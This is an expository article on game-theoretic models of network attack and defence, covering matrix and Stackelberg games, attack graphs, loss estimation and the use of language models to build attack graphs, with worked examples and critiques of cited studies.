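# Game-theoretic models of network attack and defence when countermeasures may fail

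## Network security as a game between an attacker and a defender

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Researchers who apply it to network security model the protection of a computer network as a game between two players. The defender, usually a system administrator or security officer, chooses among countermeasures, also called controls, which prevent, limit or detect attacks. Examples include patching software and switching off a service. The attacker chooses among ways to get into the network. The modeler lists both players' choices, assigns the defender a loss for each pair, and computes the choice, or random mixture of choices, that keeps the defender's loss as low as possible when the attacker makes the most damaging reply.

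Countermeasures can fail, which complicates the modelling from the start. *Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats Using Game-Theory* (Rass, König and Schauer, 2017) gives the example of a patch used against an advanced persistent threat, a long and stealthy intrusion tailored to one organisation. In the example, the intruder relies on a buffer overflow, a programming flaw through which an outsider can run code on a machine. One expert may rate the patch as highly effective because it closes the hole the intruder needs. Another may rate it as nearly useless, assuming the intruder has already used the hole to install a back door. Both ratings are defensible because neither expert can see whether the back door exists, but a compromise rating of "medium" would be wrong in either case.

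### Why an estimated probability of attack falls short

Risk managers commonly estimate risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harmful event by its impact. For deliberate attacks, the formula often has three factors: threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that intelligent opponents plan and adapt, so directly assessing the probability of their actions may give an ambiguous or mistaken number.

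*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives small examples in which the attacker knows the defender's risk analysis. In one, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker skips the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, skips the bottom two because they look too hard, and carries out the third. The ranking turns out wrong because the attacker reacted to it. A less confident attacker might instead choose whichever attack the analysis ranks first, and then a random ranking would be as accurate as the experts'.

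Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the problem. In another of their cases, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, and both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%. A successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can cut that to 100,000 at one target, or to 200,000 at both. A defender who follows a conventional analysis expects plan B and spends the whole budget guarding against it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker carries it out; otherwise the attacker turns to A. Guarding against B alone then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. If the attacker's research could only move B's chances to 0.4 or 0.8, and A's to 0.25 or 0.35, B would remain the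 better plan whatever the attacker learned, and the conventional advice would be right.

Cox recommends game models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. The modeller specifies what the attacker can do and what each outcome is worth, then calculates the likelihood of each attack. Cox writes about terrorism, but the same reasoning applies to networks, since persistent intruders typically investigate a target before they attack.

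### Players, actions and payoffs

*Game Theory Meets Network Security and Privacy* (Manshaei, Zhu and colleagues, 2013) defines a game by its players, the strategies open to each, and the payoffs. A player's action set is all the moves open to that player. A payoff is what a player gains or loses from a pair of actions, and in this field it is usually the defender's loss. When the action sets are small, the whole game fits in a table with the defender's actions as rows, the attacker's as columns and the payoffs in the cells. This is called a matrix game. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player loses the other gains.

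Rass and colleagues model an intrusion as a zero-sum game because the defender rarely knows what the attacker stands to gain. They put the defender's losses in the payoff table and assume that the attacker wants to maximise them. Few real intrusions are strictly zero-sum. For example, defacing a home page may drive away a company's customers but bring the vandal only amusement. An attacker with other aims will sometimes choose a less harmful action, so the computed loss remains an upper limit on what the defender should expect, provided the table contains the actions the attacker can take.

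A player who always takes the same action follows a pure strategy. A mixed strategy picks among actions with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues, 2019) presents this result in its review of the field.

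### A game solved by hand

The following table comes from *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* (2022), a later article by Rass, König and Schauer. Their numbers are not tied to a specific scenario, so here the rows represent patching and switching off a remote-access service, and the columns represent attacks through a buffer overflow and through remote access.

| Defender's loss | Buffer overflow | Remote access |
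|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3 | 4 |
| Switch off service | 6 | 2 |

No pair of pure strategies is stable. If the defender always patches, the attacker uses remote access and inflicts a loss of 4. The defender would then rather switch off the service and lose 2. But the attacker would respond with the buffer overflow and inflict a loss of 6, so the defender would return to patching. A defender who must always play the same row should patch, because the worst loss is then 4, compared with 6 for switching off the service.

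If the defender patches with probability p, the expected loss is 3p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 3p against the buffer overflow and 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p against remote access. The attacker will choose the attack with the larger expected loss. As p rises, the first loss falls and the second rises, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 6 − 3p = 2 + 2p gives p = 0.8 and an expected loss of 3.6.

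The same method gives the attacker's strategy. If the attacker uses the buffer overflow with probability q, the defender expects to lose 4 − q by patching and 2 + 4q by switching off the service. These losses are equal at q = 0.4, where both are again 3.6. The equilibrium is therefore (0.8, 0.2) for the defender and (0.4, 0.6) for the attacker, and neither can improve on 3.6 by changing strategy alone.

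Mixing lowers the loss that the defender can guarantee from 4 to 3.6, but only with the right odds. A defender who tossed a fair coin would expect to lose 4.5 against the buffer overflow, which is worse than patching every day. *Markov Game Modeling of Moving Target Defense for Strategic Detection of Threats* (2018) includes equal odds as a baseline for this reason and warns that randomising on intuition can do more harm than good.

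The figure of 3.6 is also an average. At equilibrium the daily loss is 2 with probability 0.12, 3 with probability 0.32, 4 with probability 0.48 and 6 with probability 0.08, so it exceeds the average 56% of the time. Each cell may also be an average. A loss of 3 could mean a certain loss of 3, or a patch that works 70% of the time and otherwise allows a loss of 10, and the equilibrium is the same in both cases.

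### What the attacker sees before moving

The calculation above assumes that each player chooses without knowing the other's choice. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes such contests as games of prior commitment, in which the players may move at different times as long as neither knows the other's move when committing. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits first, and the attacker observes the commitment before responding. The idea comes from a 1934 model of a dominant firm and its follower, and it suits a defender whose arrangements outsiders can observe. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) lists the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service among the agencies that use security games to allocate scarce protection.

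How well the defender can do may depend on how much the attacker observes. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an attacker who sees nothing, one who sees the sensors actually in place, and one who knows the probability of each arrangement but not which one was chosen. The paper proves that the Nash and Stackelberg values coincide in a zero-sum game, even one that weights the two players' payoffs differently, so a defender loses nothing by revealing the probabilities. In the game above, an attacker who knows that the defender patches with probability 0.8 can still inflict at most 3.6, whereas one who sees each day's choice can inflict at least 4. In games that are not zero-sum, committing to a mixed strategy gives the defender at least as much as any Nash equilibrium, provided an attacker who is indifferent between replies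 picks the one the defender prefers.

Lin and colleagues also show that players may have to randomise even when controls are reliable. In their example, two routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one sensor that never misses. Wherever the defender puts the sensor, the attacker prefers the other route, and the defender then wants to move the sensor there, so no pure equilibrium exists.

### What a mixed strategy means to a security team

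The plainest reading of (0.8, 0.2) is a random schedule in which the administrator chooses each morning, with these probabilities, whether to patch or switch off the service. Rass and colleagues read their own example this way. An equilibrium of (0.875, 0.125) means that the team temporarily disconnects a service every eighth day on average and applies patches in the meantime. The days must stay unpredictable because an attacker can learn a fixed schedule. The two probabilities in their example need some caution, since the 2017 article obtained them by fictitious play, a procedure in which each simulated player repeatedly responds to the other's past behaviour. In their *Correction* to the article, Rass, König and Schauer (2025) acknowledge that, for the kind of game they study, this procedure can settle on a point that is not an equilibrium.

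Other authors read the probabilities as a division of effort. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) calls the defender's mixture a "cyber security plan", which an organisation may carry out by combining several implementation levels of one control. This reading is convenient for budgeting, but it assumes, beyond what is in the matrix, that a fifth of the effort produces a fifth of the effect. That assumption fails for a firewall rule, for example, because implementing half of it does not stop half the intruders. Lin and colleagues state explicitly that a draw from their mixture puts one complete configuration in place, never a fraction of each sensor.

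*Game theoretic path selection to support security in device-to-device communications* (2017) also interprets a mixed strategy as the long-run habits of a player who adapts, the shares of different types in a population, or each player's belief about the other. The last two make the attacker's mixture easier to accept because they don't require an intruder who chooses at random. The defender can read (0.4, 0.6) as the share of each attack to expect from many intruders, or as the probability of each attack from one intruder whose choice is unknown.

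Random scheduling fails for permanent installations. Suppose the two rows were two network designs, and the defender picked one at random with the equilibrium probabilities, built it and left it in place. An attacker who could inspect the result would inflict 4 on the first design and 6 on the second, for an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. Building the first design without a random draw would have kept the loss to 4. Rass and colleagues defend using their method in one-shot situations by arguing that it shapes the range of outcomes in every round, not just the long-run total. That argument applies to a single draw that the attacker cannot see, but not to an installation that the attacker can study before attacking.

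Even when a team can switch between actions, switching may have its own cost. Liuzzi, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Computing mixed strategies equilibria in presence of switching costs*, mention servers that go offline during reconfiguration, and a guard whose random orders send them past a nearby checkpoint to a distant one. They add a term for the average cost of moving from one round's action to the next. In the worked game, two independent daily draws differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so if each change costs c, the total is 3.6 + 0.32c. This exceeds 4 once c is above 1.25, and the defender should then patch every day. For larger games, Liuzzi and colleagues prove the combined problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, and the commercial solvers they tried could not find a proven optimum for some games with 50 defender actions. The defender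 must also decide how much weight to give switching costs. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2016), which studies websites that change their configuration at random, suggests that a bank should put more weight on security than on the cost of change.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

The patch with two opposite ratings involves more than one unknown, and models differ mainly in which unknowns they represent.

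Even after both players have chosen their actions, chance determines whether a control works. A patch may miss a similar flaw, or the vendor may not have released one. A modeller can include the probability of failure in the payoff matrix cell for that pair of actions. The size of the loss remains uncertain even when the outcome of the attack is certain. A factory's managers may know roughly what an hour of stoppage costs without knowing how long the stoppage will last. Averages hide this spread, so Rass, König and Schauer fill the cells with whole loss distributions, which give the probabilities of the different losses that one pair of actions can produce.

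An attacker's goals are represented by payoffs, which the defender may not know. Zero-sum games avoid estimating them by preparing for the worst case, while Bayesian games assign probabilities to different types of attacker. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* stresses the distinction between uncertainty about payoffs and uncertainty about the opponent. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, similarly distinguishes external uncertainty, such as noisy observations, from internal uncertainty about the players' hidden characteristics. Neither zero-sum nor Bayesian games account for attacks left out of the model. Iqbal and colleagues count actions that the defender cannot anticipate among the largest problems in security applications, because the Nash equilibrium assumes that both players know all possible moves.

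Whether a patch comes too late depends on where the attacker already is. A modeller can represent each stage of an intrusion separately, but must then estimate how the game moves from one stage to another. Rass and colleagues instead include the attacker's position in the payoffs, so that a single table covers early and late intrusions. This keeps the game small but merges two failures that call for different remedies. A better patch helps if the old one missed the flaw, but the defender may have to reinstall the machine if the intruder has a back door.

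### From stochastic games to the present

The best-known early model, in Lye and Wing's *Game Strategies in Network Security* (2002), proceeds stage by stage. It describes a small network with a public web server, a file server and a workstation as a stochastic game, in which the players' actions move the network from one state to another with given probabilities, and each move brings costs and rewards. Lye and Wing report that Paul Syverson had suggested stochastic games for reasoning about hostile network nodes in 1997, David Burke had applied repeated games to information warfare in 1999, and R. Browne had analysed a team defending three hosts against worms in 2000.

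A full description of Lye and Wing's network has about four billion states, but they kept only the 18 that mattered to three attack scenarios. They measured losses in minutes of recovery time. For example, removing a compromised account and restarting the web server takes the administrator 10 minutes. The transition probabilities represent the chance that an action fails, so an attacker who keeps attacking the web server succeeds half the time. Once the server is compromised, the administrator's equilibrium strategy is to remove the account and restart at once with probability 0.67, and to install a detector for password-stealing software with probability 0.19. Starting from normal operation, the administrator's expected loss is about 207 minutes.

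That last figure is an unreliable measure of time. Lye and Wing acknowledge that they set the transition probabilities by intuition. They also gave the theft of financial data a value of 999 to mark its severity, though no amount of work would recover the data. They did show that an administrator could compute a plan for every stage of an attack, and a network manager at their university told them the results were useful.

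By 2013, Manshaei and colleagues had sorted the literature into six areas, from radio jamming and intrusion detection to privacy and cryptography. They observed that most security games set one attacker against one defender, usually with zero-sum payoffs. Theories of games with loss distributions in the cells of the payoff matrix followed from 2015. Over the same period, researchers increasingly questioned the assumptions behind security games. Lye and Wing had thought it reasonable to assume that the attacker and administrator each know what the other can do. Rass and colleagues call that questionable for stealthy intrusions, where the defender may not know that an attacker is present. Zhu goes further and regards the assumptions of full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs as increasingly untenable in modern networks. He proposes building agents on large language models that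 reason about an opponent as the contest unfolds, using game theory to structure their decisions.

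## Listing what the attacker and the defender can do

The two rows and two columns of the game solved above were given. For a real network, someone has to list the attacker's and the defender's possible actions, and the computed strategy is only as good as those lists. Rass and colleagues draw up both lists for a small network taken from a 2011 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

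### From a network to eight attack paths

*On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Three)* (Rass, 2017) describes a network of three machines: a workstation, a file server and a database server. The attacker can already run programs on the workstation and wants full control of the database server. The analyst records which services the machines offer each other (here file transfer, remote login and encrypted login) and which known weaknesses they have. Vulnerability scanners such as Nessus and OpenVAS supply much of this information.

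Each step an attacker can take has preconditions, such as an open service, and a result, such as the ability to run programs on another machine. One step's result can be a precondition for the next, so the analyst can join the steps into an attack graph, which shows the ways an attacker could get from an entry point to a target. A standard search algorithm then lists every complete path through the graph, and each one becomes a single action for the attacker.

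The attacker can get from the workstation to the file server in three ways and from the file server to the database server in two, which makes six paths through the file server. Two more paths go straight from the workstation to the database server. All eight end with a buffer overflow that turns limited access to the database server into full control. The table gives the number of steps of each type in each path.

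| Path | Passes through the file server | File-transfer steps | Remote logins | Buffer overflows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | yes | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | no | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | yes | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the original 2017 article, Rass and colleagues mistakenly included an extra step in paths 1, 4 and 7, in which an intruder already working from the file server attacked it. Their 2022 correction removes these steps. The longest path now has seven nodes, counting the start and the finish, although the corrected text still says eight. The number of paths is unchanged, but an extra step can change a risk rating because the ratings depend partly on how many steps separate the intruder from the target.

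### Countermeasures as the defender's actions

The defender's list follows from the attacker's. For each path, the analyst looks for measures that would remove a precondition or repair a weakness. Rass and colleagues offer no general procedure for this, since the answer depends on the network, but they point to the catalogues of controls in security standards such as ISO 27001. For the example they name four kinds of countermeasure:

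- Switching off services removes preconditions, but the organisation may need the services and can often spare them only for a while.
- Patching repairs known flaws, provided the vendor has released a patch, and may leave similar flaws open.
- Reinstalling a machine wipes out malware that nobody has identified, at the price of an outage.
- Organisational measures, such as security training, work for a time and then fade.

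Rass also includes "do nothing" as a row, so that the analysis can find the present arrangements good enough.

Any of these measures may fail, and because neither player controls whether one does, the model should treat failure as a possible outcome within a cell. If "a patch that works" and "a patch that fails" were separate rows, the defender would choose the one that works and expect to lose nothing. If the attacker made the choice, the patch would always fail. Rass and colleagues also treat a missing patch as a possible outcome. If the vendor releases patches only on certain days, the chance of finding none adds to the chance of failure. An administrator who decides not to patch, however, departs from the computed strategy, and the strategy's guarantee does not cover that decision.

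Rass and colleagues' model also requires the chances of success and failure to stay the same from round to round, which is often doubtful. If a patch had an independent 70% chance of working each day, it would stop the attack at least once in three days with probability 0.97. But a patch that doesn't fix the flaw today won't fix it tomorrow, so the probability may never rise above 0.7.

### Paths, single steps or types of attack

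Four kinds of countermeasure and eight paths make a table of 32 cells, and someone has to judge the loss in each. Many of these judgements are quick, because a countermeasure may not affect a particular attack. Rass suggests grouping threats with the controls that are relevant to them. Fires and fire extinguishers, for example, can go in a separate table from hacking and intrusion detection, because neither control affects the other threat.

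The number of paths is harder to limit, since it usually grows exponentially with the size of the network. If an intruder must cross ten machines in a row and has three ways onto each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths but only 30 single steps. The three-machine network has eight of each, so listing steps instead of paths gives a shorter list only in larger networks. For large graphs, Rass and colleagues therefore suggest making each single exploit an attacker action, or using a broader view of the system. One such view would give a column to each pair of asset and security objective, such as the confidentiality of the customer database.

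A smaller table that lists single exploits omits the order of the steps. It does not show that the final overflow is useless to an intruder who has not yet reached the database server, or that preventing this overflow would block all eight paths.

One of the two compromises Rass describes is to model each stage of the intrusion as a separate small game. The attacker either tries to advance or stays put to gather information, and the defender either defends or does not. A successful advance leads to the next game, and a failed one repeats the current game. This preserves the order of the steps, but the modeller must supply success probabilities for every stage.

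The simpler compromise lists general types of attack without tying them to a machine, while the defender chooses which machine to check. This makes the losses harder for experts to estimate. Rass gives the example of asking an expert what damage to expect from a code injection attack while someone is reinstalling the file server. The expert has to account for three cases in a single answer. If the intruder has not yet reached the file server, reinstalling it changes nothing. If the intruder is working on it now, reinstalling it makes what the intruder has learned about it useless. If the intruder has already passed through, reinstalling it may close the back door.

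For their worked solution, Rass and colleagues shrink the table from 4 by 8 to 2 by 2. The remaining rows are patching and switching off services, and the remaining columns are buffer overflows and remote access. They say they do this only to simplify the demonstration, and that the method is the same for a larger table. They also point out that both types of attack occur in all eight paths, so a countermeasure against either can break any path.

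The small table therefore describes a different game, because the columns of a matrix game are alternatives, but an intruder on any of the eight paths must carry out both types of attack. Suppose patching stops each overflow with probability 0.7, and switching off remote login stops each login with probability 0.6, independently at each step. Path 6 has one login and one overflow, and no path has fewer of either, so the attacker cannot do better than path 6. An attack on that path succeeds with probability 0.3 against patching and 0.4 against the switch-off, so the defender should patch every time.

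Suppose instead that the overflow and the login are separate attacks, and that each countermeasure has no effect on the other attack. If the defender patches with probability p, the overflow succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7p and the login with probability 0.4 + 0.6p. These are equal at p ≈ 0.46, where the attacker succeeds with probability 0.68. Each control is as reliable as in the earlier model, but the defender should now choose between them with nearly equal probability, and the attacker's chance of success has more than doubled.

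The smaller table makes better sense if each column stands for what the intruder still has to do. An intruder with a foothold on the database server needs only the overflow, and one who has planted a back door there may need only remote access. Rass and colleagues do have their experts allow for how far the intruder has got. On that reading, the larger figure is higher because the defender doesn't know the intruder's position. But the game is then about intruders at unknown stages, and its solution is little help in deciding which of the eight paths to guard.

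### Repeated and permanent measures

A random daily schedule suits measures that the defender can repeat often, such as patching. Training happens less often, so Rass proposes drawing the waiting time between sessions at random from an exponential distribution. If the strategy calls for 0.25 sessions a month, the average wait should be four months. Rass's printed formula multiplies by the frequency instead of dividing by it, which would produce an average wait of about a week. Experts must judge the effect of training over one period of the game. If the period is a month, they should consider an employee trained within the past month.

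Permanent measures do not fit this scheme. If the solution gives a new firewall a probability of 0.3, Rass takes this to mean that the organisation should install it, after any controls with higher probabilities. This is a rule of thumb and does not follow from the equilibrium. The computed loss is for a defender who uses one action at a time with the stated probabilities, so it does not apply once several controls are in place together. To compare combinations of controls, a modeller has to make each combination a row.

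Rass and colleagues treat a permanent choice as a game in which the attacker has only one action. The table then has a single column, and the defender picks the row with the least bad outcome, as in an ordinary decision under uncertainty. They apply this to choosing anti-malware software and to hiring guards. Rass also describes the reverse case, a table with a single row for the system as it stands, in which the column with the worst outcome is the most serious threat.

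Reducing the attacker to one column is safe only if the column contains the right losses. For an attacker who can study the defence, these are each design's worst losses. Average losses are appropriate for hazards that do not react to the defence, such as power cuts. For the two permanent network designs in the first section, an assessor who expects one buffer overflow for every three remote-access attacks would calculate average losses of 3.75 and 3 and choose the second design. An attacker who studied the finished installation would then use the overflow and inflict a loss of 6. A defender who used the worst losses would choose the first design.

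### Attacks that are not on the list

The computed loss is an upper limit only if the table lists every action open to the attacker. In the game from the first section, the defender patches with probability 0.8 and can expect to lose at most 3.6. Suppose a third attack causes a loss of 9 against patching and 5 against switching off the service. A defender who has not listed this attack would still patch with probability 0.8, and would lose 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 on average if the attacker used it. With the attack listed, the best strategy would be to patch with probability 1/7, for an expected loss of at most 5.57. The omission raises the expected loss by almost half and leads the defender to favour patching over switching off the service, when the best strategy does the opposite.

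Other mistakes in the lists do less harm. If the defender overlooks a countermeasure, the guarantee still holds, though a better one may have been available. If the analyst lists an attack that nobody can carry out, the defender may be too cautious, but the computed loss remains an upper limit, so it is safer to include a doubtful attack than to leave it out.

Broad columns are a partial remedy for unknown attacks. An expert who rates patching against "buffer overflows", rather than against one known flaw, can allow for flaws that nobody has found yet. Rass and colleagues also mention expert judgement and measures of a network's complexity as rough guides to the chance that the analysis has missed a path. They claim that their way of smoothing loss estimates accounts for zero-day attacks, which use flaws unknown to the defender, but smoothing changes the losses in existing cells and adds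 no new attack to the table.

A modeller could also add a column for "any other attack". If every countermeasure gets the maximum loss in that column, the attacker always chooses it and all defences do equally badly. The column is useful only if the ratings differ between countermeasures, which is sometimes justified. For example, reinstalling a machine removes malware that nobody has recognised, while a patch repairs only the flaws its makers knew about.

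### Generating attack graphs automatically

Analysts can also list more attacks and update the list more often if software builds the graph. Older tools such as MulVAL apply logical rules to databases of known vulnerabilities. More recent projects use large language models to read material that such rules cannot handle. These models can miss attacks, which undermines the guarantee, or invent them, which mostly makes the defender too cautious.

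*Cybersecurity AI*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues including Rass (2026), describes the project closest to the games discussed here. A language model turns the logs of a penetration test, an authorised trial attack, into an attack graph, which then serves as input to a security game. In five exercises, five models found between 70% and 90% of the key nodes that human experts had identified, usually in less than a minute, compared with 30 to 90 minutes for the experts.

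The share of nodes a model finds overstates how well it recovers whole paths. If a model found each step with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it would recover a five-step path only 33% of the time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say that the models mostly missed reconnaissance and final reporting, which matter less to a defender. Yet in two of the five exercises, every model marked one vulnerable node where the expert had marked two. There were also false positives, such as when one model labelled parts of a test report as vulnerabilities.

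The graphs also varied from one run to the next and sometimes contained loops, which the software has to remove before it can solve the game. The authors cap each graph at 25 nodes to limit invented nodes and computing time, but on a large network that cap would leave attacks out. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. However, the logs record only what the testers tried, so a better model cannot recover attacks missing from them.

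In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can work out attacks missing from their reference material. They built a knowledge base from 12,786 published vulnerabilities and 140 reports of vehicle security incidents. They then took four well-documented attacks on cars, removed each in turn from the knowledge base, and had eight models propose attack graphs from a description of the vehicle's design. Part of the scoring counts every step after an invalid one as failed, which suits path-based games well. Across 320 runs, the models could produce plausible high-level scenarios, but the technical details still needed an expert.

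Formal checking can catch some of the errors that language models make. *CVE2AP* (Cui, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates the published description of a vulnerability into a chain of actions with explicit preconditions and effects. A planning program then tests whether the chain can reach its goal and returns any errors for the model to correct. At best, 86.9% of the outputs had valid syntax and 78.6% contained a workable plan. A language model judge rated up to 93.1% as faithful to the vulnerability. The planner checks only that a chain is consistent with its own stated conditions, so a chain built on a false precondition would pass. Each chain also covers just one vulnerability, so an analyst would still have to join many to get paths like the eight above.

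*Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) combines the two traditions by using language models to help build the knowledge base and logical rules to generate the graph. Its evaluation on 54 web-security tasks measures separately whether the graph reaches the attacker's goal, whether it includes the types of vulnerability the task involves, and how many of its paths are irrelevant. Separate measures are useful because missing vulnerabilities and irrelevant paths harm a game model to very different degrees. The tests exposed gaps in the rules and in how the system translates scanner findings into them.

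## Putting payoffs on outcomes whose cost is hard to measure

Once the two lists are complete, every cell of the table needs a loss. Analysts often start from a version of the three-factor risk formula in the first section:

expected loss = impact × probability of attack × (1 − effectiveness)

Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, calculate the expected loss for each combination of a control and a target. A control's effectiveness is the probability that it stops the attack. If a theft of customer data would cost 100,000, the probability of an attempt is 0.2 and the control stops 70% of attempts, the expected loss is 100,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 6,000.

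### What the formula leaves out

Impact covers several kinds of harm, and only some have a price. In *Cybersecurity Games and Investments*, Panaousis, Fielder and colleagues divide it into lost data, damaged reputation and disrupted business. Even disruption has no fixed cost because, as Rass and colleagues point out, the cost of taking a machine offline to reinstall it depends on the workload at the time.

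The formula also has no term for the harm a control does to its owner. Panaousis and colleagues add three "indirect costs": slower systems, retraining and lower morale. These costs can affect the other factors. For example, employees who resent strict password rules may choose weak, memorable passwords, so their resentment both adds to the control's indirect costs and makes it less effective. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* uses the same kinds of indirect cost. Its printed payoff subtracts them from the damage, but its text describes a sum, which makes more sense because both are losses.

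Multiplying probability by impact can give a precise figure even when the estimate of impact is poor. *Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* considers lightning protection near Munich, where the chance of a strike is about 1.24 in a million and a repair might cost $10,000. The expected loss is about one cent (the article prints 12 cents), and the article calls it implausible to reject protection on that basis. Rejecting it looks wrong because lightning can also start a fire or kill someone, and the $10,000 includes neither. If the repair bill were the whole impact, rejecting protection would be reasonable.

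### Counting the attacker's choice twice

The solution of a game already gives the probability of each attack, so a modeller who also multiplies each payoff by the frequency of past attacks counts the attacker's choice twice. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* is open to this error, because its "threat value" for each target can reflect how often attackers go after it.

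Suppose a database is worth 100 and a website 20, and the defender can fully protect one of them each day. A defender who protects the database with probability p expects to lose 100(1 − p) if the attacker chooses the database and 20p if the attacker chooses the website. These are equal at p ≈ 0.83, where the expected loss is 16.7. If 10% of past attacks were on the database and 90% on the website, and the modeller multiplies the losses by these frequencies, the two expressions become 10(1 − p) and 18p, which are equal at p ≈ 0.36. An attacker who then attacks the database inflicts an average loss of 64.

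*Games over Probability Distributions Revisited* avoids the problem by treating the likelihood in the risk formula as the attacker's equilibrium strategy, so the cell contains only the damage from an attempted attack. Panaousis and colleagues' threat score combines attack frequency with the prevalence of a weakness, how easily an attacker can find it and how widely attackers know of it. Some of the factors other than frequency can stay in the cell, such as prevalence, which describes the network rather than the attacker's decision.

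Multiplying every payoff by the same probability that an attack occurs does not change either player's strategy. The probability does matter if the payoffs also include the cost of running a control, because the organisation pays that cost whether or not anyone attacks.

### Zero-sum losses as an upper limit

The formula says nothing about what the attacker gains. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* uses a zero-sum game partly because criminals, activists and spies have different costs and value targets differently, so separate payoffs would require a model of each. Rass and colleagues rely on the upper limit described in the first section. Let aᵢⱼ be the loss when the defender takes action i and the attacker takes action j, let pᵢ be the defender's equilibrium probabilities in the zero-sum game, and let v be its value. The proof takes two lines:

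1. For every attack j, Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ ≤ v, since otherwise the attacker would gain by switching to that attack.
2. An attacker who mixes attacks with any probabilities qⱼ therefore inflicts Σⱼ qⱼ(Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ) ≤ Σⱼ qⱼv = v.

The attacker's own payoffs appear in neither line, so the limit holds whatever the attacker wants. In the game from the first section, the defender patches with probability 0.8 and the limit is 3.6. Suppose there is also a third attack, which causes a loss of 1 against patching and 2 against the switch-off. An attacker who prefers this attack, perhaps because it makes money quickly, inflicts an expected loss of only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A defender who knew of this preference could patch every day and lose 1, which is 0.2 less than with the cautious strategy. But if the defender patched every day and was wrong about what the attacker prefers, the loss could reach 4.

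The guarantee requires correct losses as well as a complete list of attacks. Suppose the loss of 6, for a buffer overflow while the service is off, should have been 10. The same strategy then allows an expected loss of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.4. Errors matter less in rows that the defender seldom uses, so this error of 4 raises the expected loss by only 0.8. An error that doubles every loss also doubles the limit but doesn't change the best strategy. A manager who knows only the relative sizes of the losses can therefore still find the right strategy.

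The attacker's gain can differ from the defender's loss. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* gives the example of a thief who sells stolen data for a tenth of what it is worth to its owner. If the fraction is a tenth for every target, the equilibrium is the same as when gain equals loss. It may differ if the thief can sell credit card numbers but not engineering drawings.

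### Costs that depend only on a player's own action

A game can still be solved as zero-sum when the defender's payoffs include the cost of its own actions, such as retraining, even though the attacker gains nothing from that cost. For any given defender strategy, the average cost is the same whichever attack the attacker chooses. Adding it to the attacker's payoff therefore raises the payoff of every attack by the same amount and leaves the attacker's best reply unchanged. *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* justifies its zero-sum model by assuming that indirect costs rise in proportion to damage, but that assumption is unnecessary for this reason.

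Suppose that switching off the service costs 1 in lost business, which raises the losses in that row from 6 and 2 to 7 and 3. If the defender patches with probability p, the expected totals are 7 − 4p and 3 + p, which are again equal at p = 0.8. The total there is now 3.8, which is still the most the defender can expect to lose. The attacker's probability of using the buffer overflow falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The defender's strategy stays the same because the defender mixes to make the two attacks equally attractive, and the cost does not affect that comparison. The attacker's probability keeps falling and the defender's stays at 0.8 until the cost reaches 2, when the defender does better to patch every day.

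False alarms are another outcome whose cost is hard to measure. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012) describes a defender who must use the number of attacks on a file server to classify an intruder as a spy or a spammer. The defender's payoff differs from the spy's cost only by the false-alarm penalty, which depends only on the defender's threshold. Such games are called "almost zero-sum".

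Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) extend this to detectors that use many features in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*. They criticise earlier work for the "overly pessimistic" assumption that the two sides have opposite aims, but their game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum one. They improve on that work by describing the payoffs more fully, including the attacker's reward, the penalty for detection and the loss from false alarms.

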